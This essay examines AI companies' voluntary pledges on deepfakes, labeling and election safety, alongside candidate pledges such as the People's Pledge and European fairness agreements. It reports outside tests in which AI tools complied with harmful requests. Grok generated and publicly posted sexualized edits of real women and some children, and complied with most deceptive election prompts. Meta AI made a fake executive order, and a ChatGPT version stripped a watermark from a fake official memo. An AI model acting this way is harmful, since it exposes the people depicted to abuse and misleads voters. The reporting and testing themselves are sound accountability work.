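| OpenAI's app makes the video | The file contained signed data identifying it as AI-generated | OpenAI had promised the White House to mark such content, and did |
| A user posts it | The reporters left the file alone, but another user might have stripped the data | Users had promised nothing |
| The platform reads the file | Only YouTube disclosed anything, in a description that viewers had to open | TikTok and LinkedIn had announced that they would label AI video this way; Meta and Pinterest had announced it only for images |
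| The platform publishes its own copy | All eight removed the signed data | Neither industry pledge expressly required platforms to keep it |

OpenAI largely kept its promise at the first step, but the version of Sora it offered to software developers added neither the visible watermark nor the C2PA data. At the third step, TikTok and LinkedIn failed to do what they had announced. Meta broke no promise by ignoring a video, because its announcement covered only images. The fourth step probably does the most damage, because anyone who downloads the clip from a platform and posts it elsewhere shares a file with no signed data, leaving even a conscientious platform with less information for identifying it as AI-generated.

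The test shows that each company in a chain can do roughly what it promised and viewers can still get no warning, though one upload to each platform can't establish how often labeling fails. The Munich accord was supposed to help with this kind of coordination, but its signatories committed only to "exploring pathways" for sharing tools, and it had expired ten months earlier.

Visible marks don't depend on a platform to display them, but viewers may not know what they mean. Rubinson and Chomnalez found three Sora videos of police pepper-spraying protesters that had spread with the Sora logo still on them. The videos got millions of views, and many of the people who shared or commented on them seemed to think they were real.

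### How often platforms add a label

Larger upload tests better estimate the failure rate. Over three weeks in fall 2025, Indicator published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labeled 169 of them, or 33%. Google and Meta often failed to recognize content from their own generators, and TikTok labeled only videos made with its own tool. The companies that responded didn't dispute the findings and described labeling as a work in progress.

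Pinterest did best, at 55%, though its owner was the only one of the five companies that had not signed the accord. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* describes the second round, in which Pinterest and LinkedIn tied for first at 67%. YouTube labeled about half of the posts, TikTok about a third and Instagram 15 of 105. If the accord had strongly improved labeling, Pinterest should have been near the bottom, but one non-signatory is too few to show that the accord did harm.

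The explanation seems to be technical. Generators record the AI origin of a file in different ways, and most platforms look for only some of them. OpenAI and Google put the information in a C2PA manifest, while Meta puts it in ordinary photo metadata. IPTC, the standards body behind that metadata, reported in *AI disclosure on social media* (2026) that LinkedIn read only C2PA manifests and Instagram read only the photo metadata. Pinterest seemed to be the only platform that looked for both, but it missed Google's files because Google used a different version of the C2PA standard from OpenAI. Meta and Google sit on the steering committee of the coalition that runs the C2PA standard, so they had the expertise and contacts to fix this. IPTC's managing director thought they lacked only "the will to prioritize it."

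Labeling had improved considerably by the latest audit, *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026). On September 21, 2026, the researchers uploaded photorealistic images and videos from ten AI tools to four platforms, then checked for automatic labels a day later.

| Platform | Indicator, early 2026 | Rijsbosch and colleagues, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 (14%) | 14 of 17 (82%) |
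| TikTok | about a third | 10 of 17 (59%) |
| YouTube | about half | 5 of 8 (63%) |
| X | not included | 7 of 17 (41%) |

The two tests used different files and the second was small, so chance could explain the modest changes at TikTok and YouTube, but not the improvement at Instagram. Instagram labeled all five September files from Google, Meta and OpenAI, after missing most of those companies' images in the spring. The accord is very unlikely to have caused this improvement, which began more than a year after it expired. New legal duties on AI companies, which took effect in August, may have helped, as may two rounds of embarrassing headlines.

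In the September results, platforms labeled 17 of 24 uploads (71%) from the tools of White House signatories (Adobe, Google, Meta and OpenAI) and 19 of 35 (54%) from the other six tools. But platforms labeled only 3 of 14 uploads from two of those six, Kling AI and Luma. Without them, the non-signatories' rate is 76%, higher than the signatories'. Platforms labeled six of seven uploads from Grok, although its maker, xAI, had never made the White House promise. OpenAI's files had every kind of machine-readable signal that the researchers looked for, but platforms labeled only four of seven uploads.

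A year after the Washington Post's test, uploading again removed most of the C2PA data and other metadata. The watermarks that Google's and OpenAI's checking tools detect generally survived, and TikTok now added new C2PA data to videos it had labeled. Uploading, the fourth step in the video's path, therefore no longer destroys all the evidence, at least for companies that use a watermark as well as C2PA data.

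These uploads were easy cases because nobody had tampered with the files. To test how platforms handle what people really post, Rijsbosch and colleagues also collected posts by searching for words such as "war", "flood" and "trump". They identified 43 realistic fakes among 400 of these posts, and 14 of the 43 (33%) had a platform label. Half of all the realistic fakes with a known view count had at least 160,000 views. The researchers counted a post as synthetic only when they could see clear signs, and five posts that they could not classify as synthetic had an AI label, so they probably missed the most convincing fakes. Their figure for unlabeled posts is therefore more likely too low than too high, though 43 posts is a small sample for judging four platforms.

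### Grok and the sexualized images of 2025–26

The most serious failure of an image generator so far occurred on X in late December 2025 and early January 2026, and had little to do with elections. Users asked Grok to alter photographs of real women, and in some cases children, to show them in bikinis or almost nothing. Grok posted many of the results publicly, in reply to the request and often under the woman's own photograph.

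Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation of X on January 12, California's attorney general began investigating xAI two days later, and the European Commission opened a case on January 26. After governments had started to threaten action, X made two changes. It first limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying subscribers, and in mid-January it announced that Grok on X would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing.

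It would be easy to tell this as the story of a broken pledge, but X and xAI had promised very little that applied:

| Pledge | X or xAI? | Did it cover these images? |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, 2023–24 | Neither | No. The relevant clause concerns marking |
| Munich accord, 2024 | X signed | No. It covered election content and had expired |
| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 | xAI signed | Hardly. They mostly concern severe risks, with a promise to help users recognize AI images |
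| Promises to the White House on sexual images made without consent, September 2024 | Neither | Yes, for the companies that made them |

Marking the pictures as AI-generated would not have solved the problem, because everyone could already see that Grok had made them. A woman is harmed when a stranger undresses her in a photograph, whether or not anybody believes the picture is real. The promise that mattered here was the last one, in which Adobe, Anthropic, Cohere, Microsoft and OpenAI said they would test their models to keep them from producing such images.

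WIRED found that Grok was still hosting sexualized videos of famous women months after xAI had promised to stop the abuse. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reported that ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI refused similar requests from WIRED, while Gemini refused one and accepted another. These results are weak evidence that the September 2024 promise changed behavior. OpenAI and Anthropic had made it and xAI had not, but Claude doesn't generate photorealistic images, so Anthropic gave up nothing by refusing, and Meta AI refused although Meta had not made the promise. The companies that signed probably already intended to block such requests. A company that markets its chatbot as willing to answer what others reject, as X did with Grok, has an obvious reason not to sign.

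### The companies' own figures for 2024

AI companies can report figures that no outside tester could produce. OpenAI reported that in the month before the 2024 US election, ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of Trump, Vance, Harris, Walz or Biden. Meta reported refusing 590,000 requests for images of the same five people in that month.

These figures fit the tests in which DALL-E refused to depict candidates. They show that many people asked for such pictures, but not how many got them. OpenAI did not publish the refusal rate. If ChatGPT refused 99% of these requests, it produced about 2,500 pictures, and if it refused 90%, it produced about 28,000. Some of the refused requests must have been for jokes or birthday cards, and someone who rephrased a request ten times could count as ten refusals.

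Meta also estimated that AI content about elections, politics and social topics made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checking partners rated during the major elections of 2024. The estimate depends on fact-checkers noticing that AI was involved, which is difficult, as the German coders found. Because it is a share, it would also stay low if ordinary misinformation was plentiful. Still, fact-checkers focus on posts that spread widely, so a figure this low would be surprising if convincing deepfakes had been swaying large numbers of voters on Facebook.

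### Whether a quiet 2024 means the accord worked

Supporters of the accord can argue that it helped, since the companies promised to act and refused hundreds of thousands of requests, and the feared wave of deepfakes never came. Some experts similarly told PolitiFact at the time that safeguards and legislation had limited the harm. One believed that the attention from advocates, governments and researchers "did matter."

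How far the quiet year supports the accord depends on how likely a quiet year was without it. Suppose that somebody thought at the start of 2024 that the accord had an even chance of working, and that if it worked, the chance of a quiet year was 90%. If the chance would have been only 30% without a working accord, then the quiet year should raise their confidence to

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.3) = 75%.

But if the chance of a quiet year was 80% anyway, their confidence should rise only to

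0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%,

which is barely more than they started with.

The product tests suggest that refusals by the signatories' tools were not the main reason a crisis was avoided, because convincing fakes were not hard to get. Voice-cloning tools complied four times out of five that spring, and Midjourney was still making misleading pictures of both candidates in June. On August 13, Grok's image generator became available on one of the country's largest political platforms. For the last twelve weeks of the campaign, anyone whose request ChatGPT refused could try Grok, which had complied with 16 of NewsGuard's 20 prompts. People made many AI pictures, but mostly as memes and jokes. Those who wanted to mislead voters kept using text and old video clips, which were cheaper and worked well enough.

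The accord may have helped platforms find and remove deceptive posts, even if it didn't work at the generators. Outsiders can't rule this out, because the platforms never published how much they found. But the accord probably had little to do with the two platform measures that PolitiFact mentioned, Meta's disclosure rule for political advertisers and TikTok's automatic labels, since both companies already had rules on disclosing AI when they signed.

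Attention from journalists and officials may well have made companies more careful in 2024, as PolitiFact's expert believed. The accord was one result of that attention, so its effect is hard to separate from the effect of the attention itself. A better test would be an election in which many campaigns wanted to use synthetic media while the companies' promises were still in force. American campaigns used far more synthetic media in 2026, but the accord had ended more than a year earlier.

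## Promises that lapsed, were narrowed or were withdrawn

The Munich accord's commitments expired at the end of 2024, so by the 2026 midterms the signatories were free to drop any measures they had taken under it. AI companies had also made safety promises with no end date, but some rewrote them as their models improved.

Breaches, revisions and lapses are different, though critics often call them all promise-breaking. A company breaches a pledge when it acts against the text in force at the time. It revises the pledge when it first publishes a new text that permits the same conduct. A pledge lapses when its end date passes without renewal. Revisions and lapses show how easily a company could get out of a pledge, but only a breach shows that it ignored one.

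### The accord after 2024

In a letter that Senator Mark Warner's office (2024) released that May, Warner told the signatories that the accord would ultimately be measured by the "efficacy – and durability" of what they adopted. The signatories do not seem to have renewed or replaced the accord before the midterms. In June 2026, more than 20 civil society groups asked companies in Verified Voting's *A Call to Tech Companies* (2026) to "commit, or re-commit" to the accord's eight promises for future elections, which they would have had little reason to do if a successor had existed.

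The groups also complained that several platforms had rolled back their election programs over the previous year and a half, and that platforms increasingly relied on user-written notes. That period began almost exactly when the accord expired, so the accord may have been restraining the platforms, though the timing alone doesn't prove it.

But the politics changed at the same time. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, and Meta announced that month that it would end its American fact-checking program. Platforms also withdrew from parts of the European Union's code on disinformation. The analyst Tim Bernard notes in *How OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic Plan to Handle the 2026 US Midterms* (2026) that AI companies were facing accusations of bias against conservatives, and that Trump had threatened Mark Zuckerberg with jail over a politically neutral donation to election offices in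 2020. In the compliance condition, c had risen sharply. The accord might not have prevented the rollbacks even if it had still been in force, because a platform that relied on users' notes could argue that it was still "seeking to appropriately address" deceptive content.

Better data would help separate these explanations. In August 2026 Representative Kevin Mullin and 18 colleagues asked Meta how much content it had removed since January 2025, compared with 2024 and 2023, according to his office. Even those figures would need careful interpretation, because a platform that narrows its rules will remove less content even if it searches just as much.

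### Senator Warner's letters

On March 16, 2026, Senator Mark Warner wrote to 17 companies. Nine had signed the accord, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and TikTok, and eight had not, including Midjourney, xAI, Pinterest and Reddit. He called voluntary efforts like the accord "imperfect and no substitute for comprehensive federal legislation", but also said they were some of the only meaningful protections available before the midterms. *Warner Pushes Tech Companies to Take Action Against Deepfakes, Maliciously Manipulated Media* (2026), from his office, lists six measures he wanted from makers of AI and editing tools and ten he wanted from platforms.

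Several of Warner's requests were more demanding than anything in the accord. He asked toolmakers for prominent visible watermarks as well as provenance data. He also asked them to require the same marks from any company that resold or repackaged their tools, which would address researchers' finding that marks were missing when outsiders deployed a developer's model. He asked platforms to screen uploads for marks and to keep a public database of synthetic media that broke their rules, which would let outsiders see some of what platforms find. In other requests, he asked companies only to "consider" a step.

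Biometric Update's *Senator presses tech platforms to crack down on deepfakes before midterms* presented Warner's letter as saying that voluntary promises were no longer enough, but every measure Warner listed was also voluntary. Warner (2026) sent every company the same text, and so asked Anthropic to watermark its images even though it makes no image generator.

No company seems to have replied publicly to Warner's 2026 request, whereas most of the companies he contacted in 2024 answered him. The accord may explain some of the difference, because its signatories had promised to tell the public what they were doing, and Warner could ask them about a specific text. But he also chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee in 2024, whereas in 2026 he was in the minority, and this time he invited companies to commit publicly to his measures without asking any questions or setting a deadline.

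Two House members, Republican Mike Lawler and Democrat Josh Gottheimer, did set a deadline that May, giving seven companies 30 days to explain how they would keep political bias and false voting information out of their chatbots' answers, MeriTalk reported. They also asked whether the companies would release any audits of those answers before November. Their questions were mostly about chatbots, not deepfakes.

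DiMolfetta (2026), in *Democrats warn tech firms of election security 'backsliding' ahead of midterms*, reports that by October Democrats were accusing the companies of "backsliding". In a release carried by Targeted News Service, Warner and three other senior Democrats urged the companies to "enhance--not reduce" their election security work in the final days before the midterms. Warner told reporters on October 21 that he had sent a "fairly testy letter", probably this same appeal, to 25 large technology companies. Belmore (2026), in *Warner says tech companies failed to keep deepfake promises*, reports that he said the companies had "hugely failed" to keep a promise to remove or clearly label fake election content made with AI.

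If Warner meant the accord, he misstated its terms. The signatories never promised to remove fakes or to label all of them, and their actual commitments had expired almost 22 months earlier, so companies could no longer breach them. Still, his complaint suggests that a pledge can affect a company's reputation after it lapses, because politicians and voters remember roughly what the company promised but not the qualifiers or the end date. This may give companies some reason to continue their practices, but it may also make them less willing to sign another pledge.

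Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November. Hendrix and Jackson (2026), in *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*, point out that the party will have subpoena power from January 3, 2027. A committee could then demand the records that platforms declined to publish under the accord, including those from 2024.

### What companies planned for the midterms

Without a common text, each company decided for itself what to promise. Bernard compared their statements in June 2026:

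| Company | Signed the accord? | Plan for the midterms by June | Synthetic media |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Yes | Yes | C2PA data and SynthID watermarks, with a public tool to check images for them |
| Google | Yes | Yes, on a general elections page | SynthID on its generative products; nothing specific on stopping users from making deceptive content |
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | Makes no image, video or audio generators |
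| Meta | Yes | Yes | Labels on AI advertisements and detection of C2PA data in posts; nothing on safeguards for Meta AI |
| Microsoft | Yes | No update | Earlier promises on deepfakes and C2PA, neither renewed nor withdrawn |
| xAI | No, though X did | No | No clear election policy |

The companies with plans gave much of their attention to chatbots. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026), published in April, began with political bias. OpenAI and Anthropic both arranged to use voting information from Democracy Works, a nonprofit. According to OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026), that information was live in ChatGPT by October 20, two weeks before election day. The accord did not cover AI-written text, so the companies' plans were broader in this respect.

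Axios' *OpenAI readies cyber, misinformation defenses ahead of elections* (2026) reports that OpenAI also endorsed two federal bills on AI and elections. Bernard observes that neither bill seems to burden the companies whose models make deceptive media. An AI company gives up little by supporting such bills, and could even benefit if legislators then feel less need to regulate the toolmakers.

When the Brennan Center repeated its spring tests in October, some of the products had changed. Gemini no longer put a visible watermark on its images, although Warner had asked for one in March. Meta AI made a picture of a fake executive order on mail voting, with some garbled text, that it had refused to make in April. ChatGPT had become stricter. In the spring, Ahmed reports, its faster version would remove a "fictional" watermark from a fake Homeland Security memo on request, while a slower version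 would not. In October the faster version drew the memo as a cartoon and the slower one refused the request.

Google and Meta loosened safeguards on their image generators, but neither broke its plan, because neither had promised much about what its generator would refuse or visibly mark. The testers got a response from Grok stating that election disinformation was not on its list of disallowed activities. Chatbots are unreliable sources on their makers' rules, but this response is consistent with Bernard's finding that xAI had no clear election policy.

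### What continued without the accord

A practice caused by a pledge should usually start after the pledge and weaken when it ends. Several of OpenAI's practices did neither. In January 2024, a month before the accord, OpenAI published a plan for that year's elections that included adding C2PA data to its images, directing Americans to official voting information and restricting political campaigning with its tools. It was still doing some version of all three in 2026. Something other than the accord must explain why these practices began, and probably why they continued.

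It is harder to tell whether the accord changed LinkedIn's behavior. In 2026 the company was still using the C2PA labels it had linked to the accord. The accord may have prompted the labels, and LinkedIn may have kept them because removing a working system takes effort and invites criticism. But LinkedIn might have adopted them even without the accord. To find out, researchers would need evidence from inside the company, such as when engineers first proposed the labels.

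Some practices expanded. YouTube gave politicians access to its likeness-detection tool, and OpenAI added SynthID alongside its C2PA data. Anthropic described in some detail how it had tested whether its models would help with election manipulation, although the accord did not require companies to publish their tests. Laws make it harder to tell how much the pledges contributed. California's AI Transparency Act, which took effect in August 2026, requires large companies to provide provenance data and free detection tools.

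The clearest loss when the accord ended was joint reporting, in which companies with very different businesses covered the same eight commitments. In 2026, each company that published a plan chose its own topics, and Microsoft could stay silent without leaving a visible gap in a common set of reports.

### When a company can rewrite its own promise

Many of the AI industry's safety promises are policies that one company writes and can change. The company can therefore announce a weaker version instead of keeping or breaking the original, an option that the compliance condition doesn't include. Let V be the harm to the company from that announcement, mostly from bad publicity. The company keeps its original promise only if c is smaller than both p(R + S) and V.

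Suppose a company would lose 10 units by keeping its promise and an expected 12 by breaking it. If those are its only options, it will keep the promise. But if it would lose only 5 by announcing a revision, it will revise the promise instead. Better monitoring doesn't prevent this, because the company isn't trying to hide the revision.

One of OpenAI's revisions bears directly on deception. Its first *Preparedness Framework*, published in December 2023, tracked four kinds of risk from its most capable models: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, models acting autonomously, and persuasion. Persuasion meant the ability of AI-generated content to change what people believe and do. OpenAI scored each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and promised to release a model only if every score was medium or lower after safeguards. It rated GPT-4o's persuasion risk as medium in 2024.

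In April 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from its list of tracked risks, which then covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. OpenAI said it wanted the framework to cover harms that were severe, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and also sudden or irreversible. It said it would address persuasion through its rules for how models behave, its limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and its investigations of misuse. Oren Etzioni, an AI researcher who founded a nonprofit to detect political deepfakes, told Fortune that the change was a mistake because models were becoming more persuasive.

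OpenAI's reasoning is defensible because propaganda usually works slowly, many people contribute to it, and a laboratory test of persuasion may not predict much about an election. But the replacements lack the old promise's threshold, which could stop a release, and depend mainly on OpenAI catching users who break its rules.

One of the replacements has since become less clear. Bernard found that in 2026 OpenAI's formal policy still banned any use of its products for political campaigning, while its midterms statement prohibited "scaled campaign messaging" and suggested that other campaign uses were acceptable. A narrower rule may be easier to enforce, particularly now that most political consultants use AI every week. But anyone who accepted the removal of persuasion in 2025 because of the ban on campaigning would have reason to feel let down.

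None of this was a breach, since OpenAI published the new framework before relying on it. But Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, objected that its list of changes did not mention that it no longer promised to test every fine-tuned version of a model. A revision that readers can find only by comparing two documents avoids much of V.

### Anthropic's scaling policy

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* concerns catastrophic risks and barely covers synthetic media, but the company has revised it repeatedly and explained why. In the first version, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures could not keep up.

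In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed that it had breached the policy by finishing one set of evaluations three days late. It judged that the delay had posed little risk, which seems right. Outsiders might never have learned of the delay if Anthropic had not disclosed it.

In May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4 under stricter security rules, Anthropic narrowed those rules so that they no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders stealing a model. Anthropic described the change as clarifying which threats the rules covered. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that the company had weakened the requirement just before it would apply.

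In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its unconditional promise to pause with a promise to consider delaying development if it was leading the race and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. This is closer to a promise to abstain if others do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that stopping alone would not help anyone if competitors were "blazing ahead". Campaigns A and B face the same problem when a third campaign has not signed.

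Chris Painter of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. Critics could add that Anthropic knew about its competitors when it made the original promise in 2023. If the promise was always meant to hold only while rivals cooperated, the company should have said so in the promise.

Anthropic also promised to publish regular reports on the risks of its models and to have outsiders review some of them. The revision therefore required less of the company but made its conduct easier to check. Whether that is a good trade depends on whether anyone can penalize Anthropic for what the reports reveal.

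### The Seoul commitments

A promise made jointly to governments should be harder to rewrite. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework was to set thresholds for intolerable risk, and the company would not develop or release a model if it could not keep the model's risks below them.

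One part of the commitment was easy to check because it had a deadline. METR later found that 12 of the 20 companies had published frameworks. The other eight had apparently breached the commitment, although some could argue that they built no frontier models.

xAI's case was less clear. It published a document in time for the Paris summit but marked it as a draft, applied it only to future systems, and promised a revised version within three months. It then missed its own deadline and published the final policy in August 2025. Critics could fairly say that a draft with no force over existing models was not the framework xAI had promised. The missed deadline is harder to dispute, because xAI had chosen the date itself.

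Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available to the public in March 2025 but did not publish a detailed safety report until weeks later. That August, 60 British politicians signed a letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing Google of violating its Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was honoring them, and that the model had gone through safety checks that included outside testers. It had also described the March release as experimental. The politicians had a good argument that publishing the evidence after millions of people can use a model defeats the purpose. Their claim that Google had broken the commitments was weaker, because the Seoul text sets no deadline for publishing a safety report after a release. It requires only that companies be open about how they carry out their commitments, with an exception for sensitive commercial information.

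The Seoul commitments also let each company set its own thresholds, though no company can change the shared text alone. If a model is about to cross a threshold, the company can redefine the threshold and still comply with the commitments.

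## Pledges backed by a penalty, a review body or a law

The companies that signed in Seoul agreed to no penalty for a breach. Signatories of other pledges have promised to pay for breaches or allowed a panel to hear complaints. Legislators have also turned parts of some voluntary pledges into law. The best-documented case is an American pledge unrelated to AI.

### The People's Pledge

In January 2012, Senator Scott Brown of Massachusetts, a Republican, and his Democratic challenger, Elizabeth Warren, agreed to keep outside groups' advertising out of their race. They could not order the groups to stop, and the Supreme Court had ruled in 2010 that the government could not limit independent election spending by corporations. So the candidates agreed to penalize their own campaigns. If an outside group ran an advertisement that supported Brown or attacked Warren, Brown's campaign would pay half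 the advertisement's cost to a charity Warren chose. Warren's campaign would do the same if an advertisement supported her or attacked Brown.

The agreement, reproduced in Blue Mass Group's *Warren and Brown sign agreement to fend off third party advertising* (2012), covered television, radio and online advertising, including ads by the candidates' party committees. A campaign had three days to pay once it knew an ad's source, duration and total cost. The candidates also wrote jointly to outside groups, warning them that "your spending will damage the candidate you intend to help."

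That depends on how much the outside advertising is worth to the candidate. Suppose a group spends $1 million and the candidate must pay $500,000. If the group's advertising helps as much as $700,000 of the campaign's own advertising would, the candidate still comes out $200,000 ahead. If it helps only as much as $400,000 would, the candidate loses $100,000.

*Contracting Around Citizens United* (Sitaraman, 2014) gives two reasons to expect the lower value. The law restricts coordination between groups and campaigns, so a group's message may not fit the candidate's strategy. Candidates can also buy airtime near an election more cheaply than outside groups can. Sitaraman was Warren's policy director when the campaigns drafted the pledge, so he is well informed but not neutral.

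In the compliance condition, the probability of detection (p) was high because anyone could see a television advertisement and look up its cost in the station's public records. The pledge also set the penalty (S) in advance, so nobody had to negotiate one during the campaign. A lawsuit would have been too slow to matter, and Sitaraman thinks the main reason to pay was still reputation, since a candidate who refused would have broken a recent promise while voters were watching.

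Outside groups triggered the penalty twice, both times for Brown in March 2012. A small political action committee ran online advertisements supporting him. He owed nearly $337, according to the Associated Press (2012), but chose to give $1,000. Then the American Petroleum Institute, an oil industry group, ran advertisements backing his position on oil taxes. His campaign argued that the pledge did not cover issue advertisements, but it agreed to pay after Warren's campaign complained. ABC News' *Scott Brown Donates $35K to Autism Charity to Satisfy Anti-Super PAC Pledge* (2012) gives the amount as $35,545, which probably includes the earlier $1,000. Brown also agreed that the pledge would cover issue advertisements from then on.

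### Whether it kept outside money away

Common Cause, which campaigns for limits on money in politics, compared the race with three other competitive Senate races that year. Outside groups accounted for 9% of spending in Massachusetts, compared with 47% in Ohio, 62% in Virginia and 64% in Wisconsin, the Valley Advocate reported. Common Cause also found that 36% of television advertisements in Massachusetts were negative, against an average of 84% in the other states.

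These comparisons probably exaggerate the effect. Brown and Warren raised so much money themselves that outside spending would have been a smaller share of the total even without the pledge. And 97% of outside groups' advertisements in the other states were negative, so keeping such groups off the air would make advertising less negative overall even if the candidates attacked each other just as much.

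The behavior of individual groups is better evidence. By December 2011, Crossroads GPS, a group linked to the Republican strategist Karl Rove, had spent $1.12 million on advertisements attacking Warren. After the candidates signed the pledge, the group stopped advertising in Massachusetts but continued in other states. In August 2012 reporters learned that a sister group had told donors about plans for television advertisements in Massachusetts. Warren called on Brown to remind Rove of the pledge, and the advertisements never ran. This is hard to explain without the pledge, and no AI pledge has produced such clear evidence of an effect.

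However, some of the money went to recorded phone calls and mail, which the pledge did not cover. By October 2012, Crossroads GPS had spent $215,875 on calls attacking Warren, according to Dooling, who wrote about the race for PR Watch. The League of Conservation Voters was spending $200,000 on mail attacking Brown. These sums were much smaller than the groups' usual television budgets, so the pledge still seems to have reduced outside spending overall.

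### Why few candidates copied it

The advocacy groups Public Citizen and Common Cause promoted the pledge by writing to candidates in more than 100 races. Public Citizen's *Pledge to Deter Outside Spending in Elections Made Strides in 2014* (2014) later counted proposals in 18 races that year, up from two in 2012. Few of the proposals led to an agreement.

| Race | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
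| Massachusetts Senate, Democratic primary, 2013 | Edward Markey and Stephen Lynch | Both signed, and added mail |
| Massachusetts Senate, general election, 2013 | Markey to Gabriel Gomez (R) | Gomez refused |
| Massachusetts 5th District, Democratic primary, 2013 | Five Democrats | All five signed |
| Rhode Island governor, Democratic primary, 2014 | Three leading Democrats | All three signed, with a penalty of 100% |
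| New Hampshire Senate, 2014 | Jeanne Shaheen (D) to Scott Brown (R) | Brown refused |
| Kentucky Senate, 2014 | Alison Lundergan Grimes (D) to Mitch McConnell (R) | McConnell's campaign rejected it |
| Alaska Senate, 2014 | Dan Sullivan (R) to Mark Begich (D) | Begich's campaign dismissed it |

All the later agreements in the table were between Democrats in primaries, and all the refusals came in contests between the parties. Money explains much of this difference. GBH's *Markey Calls for People's Pledge, Gomez Balks* (2013) reported that Markey had $4.6 million and Gomez had $500,000 in April 2013. Only Gomez, therefore, needed outside help. Sitaraman suggests that Brown and Warren could agree because each feared that the other would attract more outside money. Brown lost that race and was less interested in a pledge two years later.

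Candidates also learned to use the proposal against their opponents. WBUR's *Candidates Ramping Up Calls For People's Pledge* (2014) reports that Begich's campaign complained that Sullivan had left a pledge at its office without negotiating. An opponent who refuses looks afraid of clean elections, so a candidate can propose a pledge in the hope of gaining from a refusal.

Others objected on principle. Wachob (2015) argues in *The People's Pledge Gimmick*, a paper from a group that opposes limits on political spending, that the pledge is bad for voters and that politicians' hostility to outside groups is an unsurprising reaction to a new source of criticism. This is a serious objection to keeping all outside advertising out of a race, but it is much weaker against a pledge that excludes only fabricated video.

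Public Citizen wrote that the People's Pledge had an "almost perfect track record" when candidates signed jointly. In Rhode Island, it seems to have kept outside groups from buying broadcast and print advertisements (Crowther 2014, *'People's Pledge' Cut Outside Spending in Rhode Island Democratic Gubernatorial Primary*). But candidates who expected to need outside money did not sign, so this record provides little evidence of what would happen if they did.

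A similar penalty could work for AI advertising. Two candidates could agree that whenever one of them, or an outside group supporting one of them, runs an unlabeled AI advertisement, the candidate it helps will pay half the ad's cost to charity. The penalty would average about $275,000, based on the Wesleyan Media Project's September 2026 figures.

It would be harder to enforce than the original. Someone would have to establish that AI made the video, and the candidates would need to set a fixed penalty for posts that cost nothing to publish. They would also have to guard against what Sitaraman calls sham advertisements, in which one candidate's supporters pose as the other's to trigger the penalty.

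### Review panels in Vienna and Cologne

In January 2025 parties in Vienna drew up a fairness agreement for that spring's city election. According to the text published by NEOS, a liberal party, signatories may not make or spread "false, misleading or demeaning" AI-generated images, video or sound. The examples include deepfakes of candidates saying or doing things they never said or did.

Germany's fairness agreement, signed a month earlier, required a label on every AI image. Vienna's agreement does not mention labels. Under it, a party could post an unlabeled AI picture of a tram, but not a demeaning picture of a rival, even with a label. Vienna's rule comes closer to what harms voters, but people will often disagree about whether a picture is demeaning.

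The agreement therefore provides for a panel with one representative from each signatory. Only signatories can report a breach. The text sets no deadline or voting rule, does not require the panel to publish its decisions and names no penalty. The panel's members also compete for votes, so they have reasons to condemn a rival unfairly, or to stay silent so that the rival will do the same. The panel does not seem to have published any ruling on AI content, which may mean that the parties behaved well or that they saw no point in complaining.

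The signatories acknowledged that no party can fully control what its members and sympathizers post, but promised to use every legal means to get offending material removed or toned down once they knew about it.

The agreement also restates some of the city's campaign finance rules, which a public body does enforce. In November 2025 the Wiener Unabhängiger Parteienprüfsenat (2025), Vienna's independent panel on party finance, imposed a €1,000 fine, partly under the rule that parties must publish a campaign spending report a week before the vote. The panel was applying the law, so the agreement made no difference to the fine. Even this legal penalty came more than six months after the election and was tiny compared with the €5 million each party could spend.

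In Cologne, seven parties, including the CDU, SPD and Greens, agreed before the September 2025 local elections not to campaign at migrants' expense, and Protestant and Catholic ombudspeople monitored the agreement. It does not seem to mention AI, since a Baden-Württemberg version has no AI clause and describes the Cologne agreement as identically worded (Flüchtlingsrat Baden-Württemberg's *Fairness-Abkommen für den Wahlkampf zu den Landtagswahlen am 8. März 2026*).

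The main dispute was over a CDU leaflet opposing a shelter for 500 refugees. The European Conservative's *The Crumbling of Cologne's Multicultural Consensus* quotes the leaflet's slogan as "No to large-scale accommodation. For a safe, liveable borough." The ombudspeople said some of the CDU's statements could be misunderstood, but they found no demeaning language and said parties were free to debate the shelter. Serap Güler, the local CDU leader, declined to retract anything, according to Particle.news' *Cologne Fairness Pact Draws Fire as AfD Rejects Rules*, and there was no further penalty to impose.

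Hyphen's *German voters show us what happens when anti-migrant rhetoric is banned* (2025) reports that the tabloid Bild called the agreement a "bizarre gag agreement" and that an editor at the Frankfurter Allgemeine warned that it would help the AfD, which the organizers had excluded. A rebuke from the ombudspeople may therefore have done the CDU no harm, and could even have pleased some of its voters. In the compliance condition, R can be negative if a signatory's supporters dislike the pledge. This is less likely with pledges against deepfakes, because few voters say they approve of faking an opponent's words.

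### The EU's disinformation code

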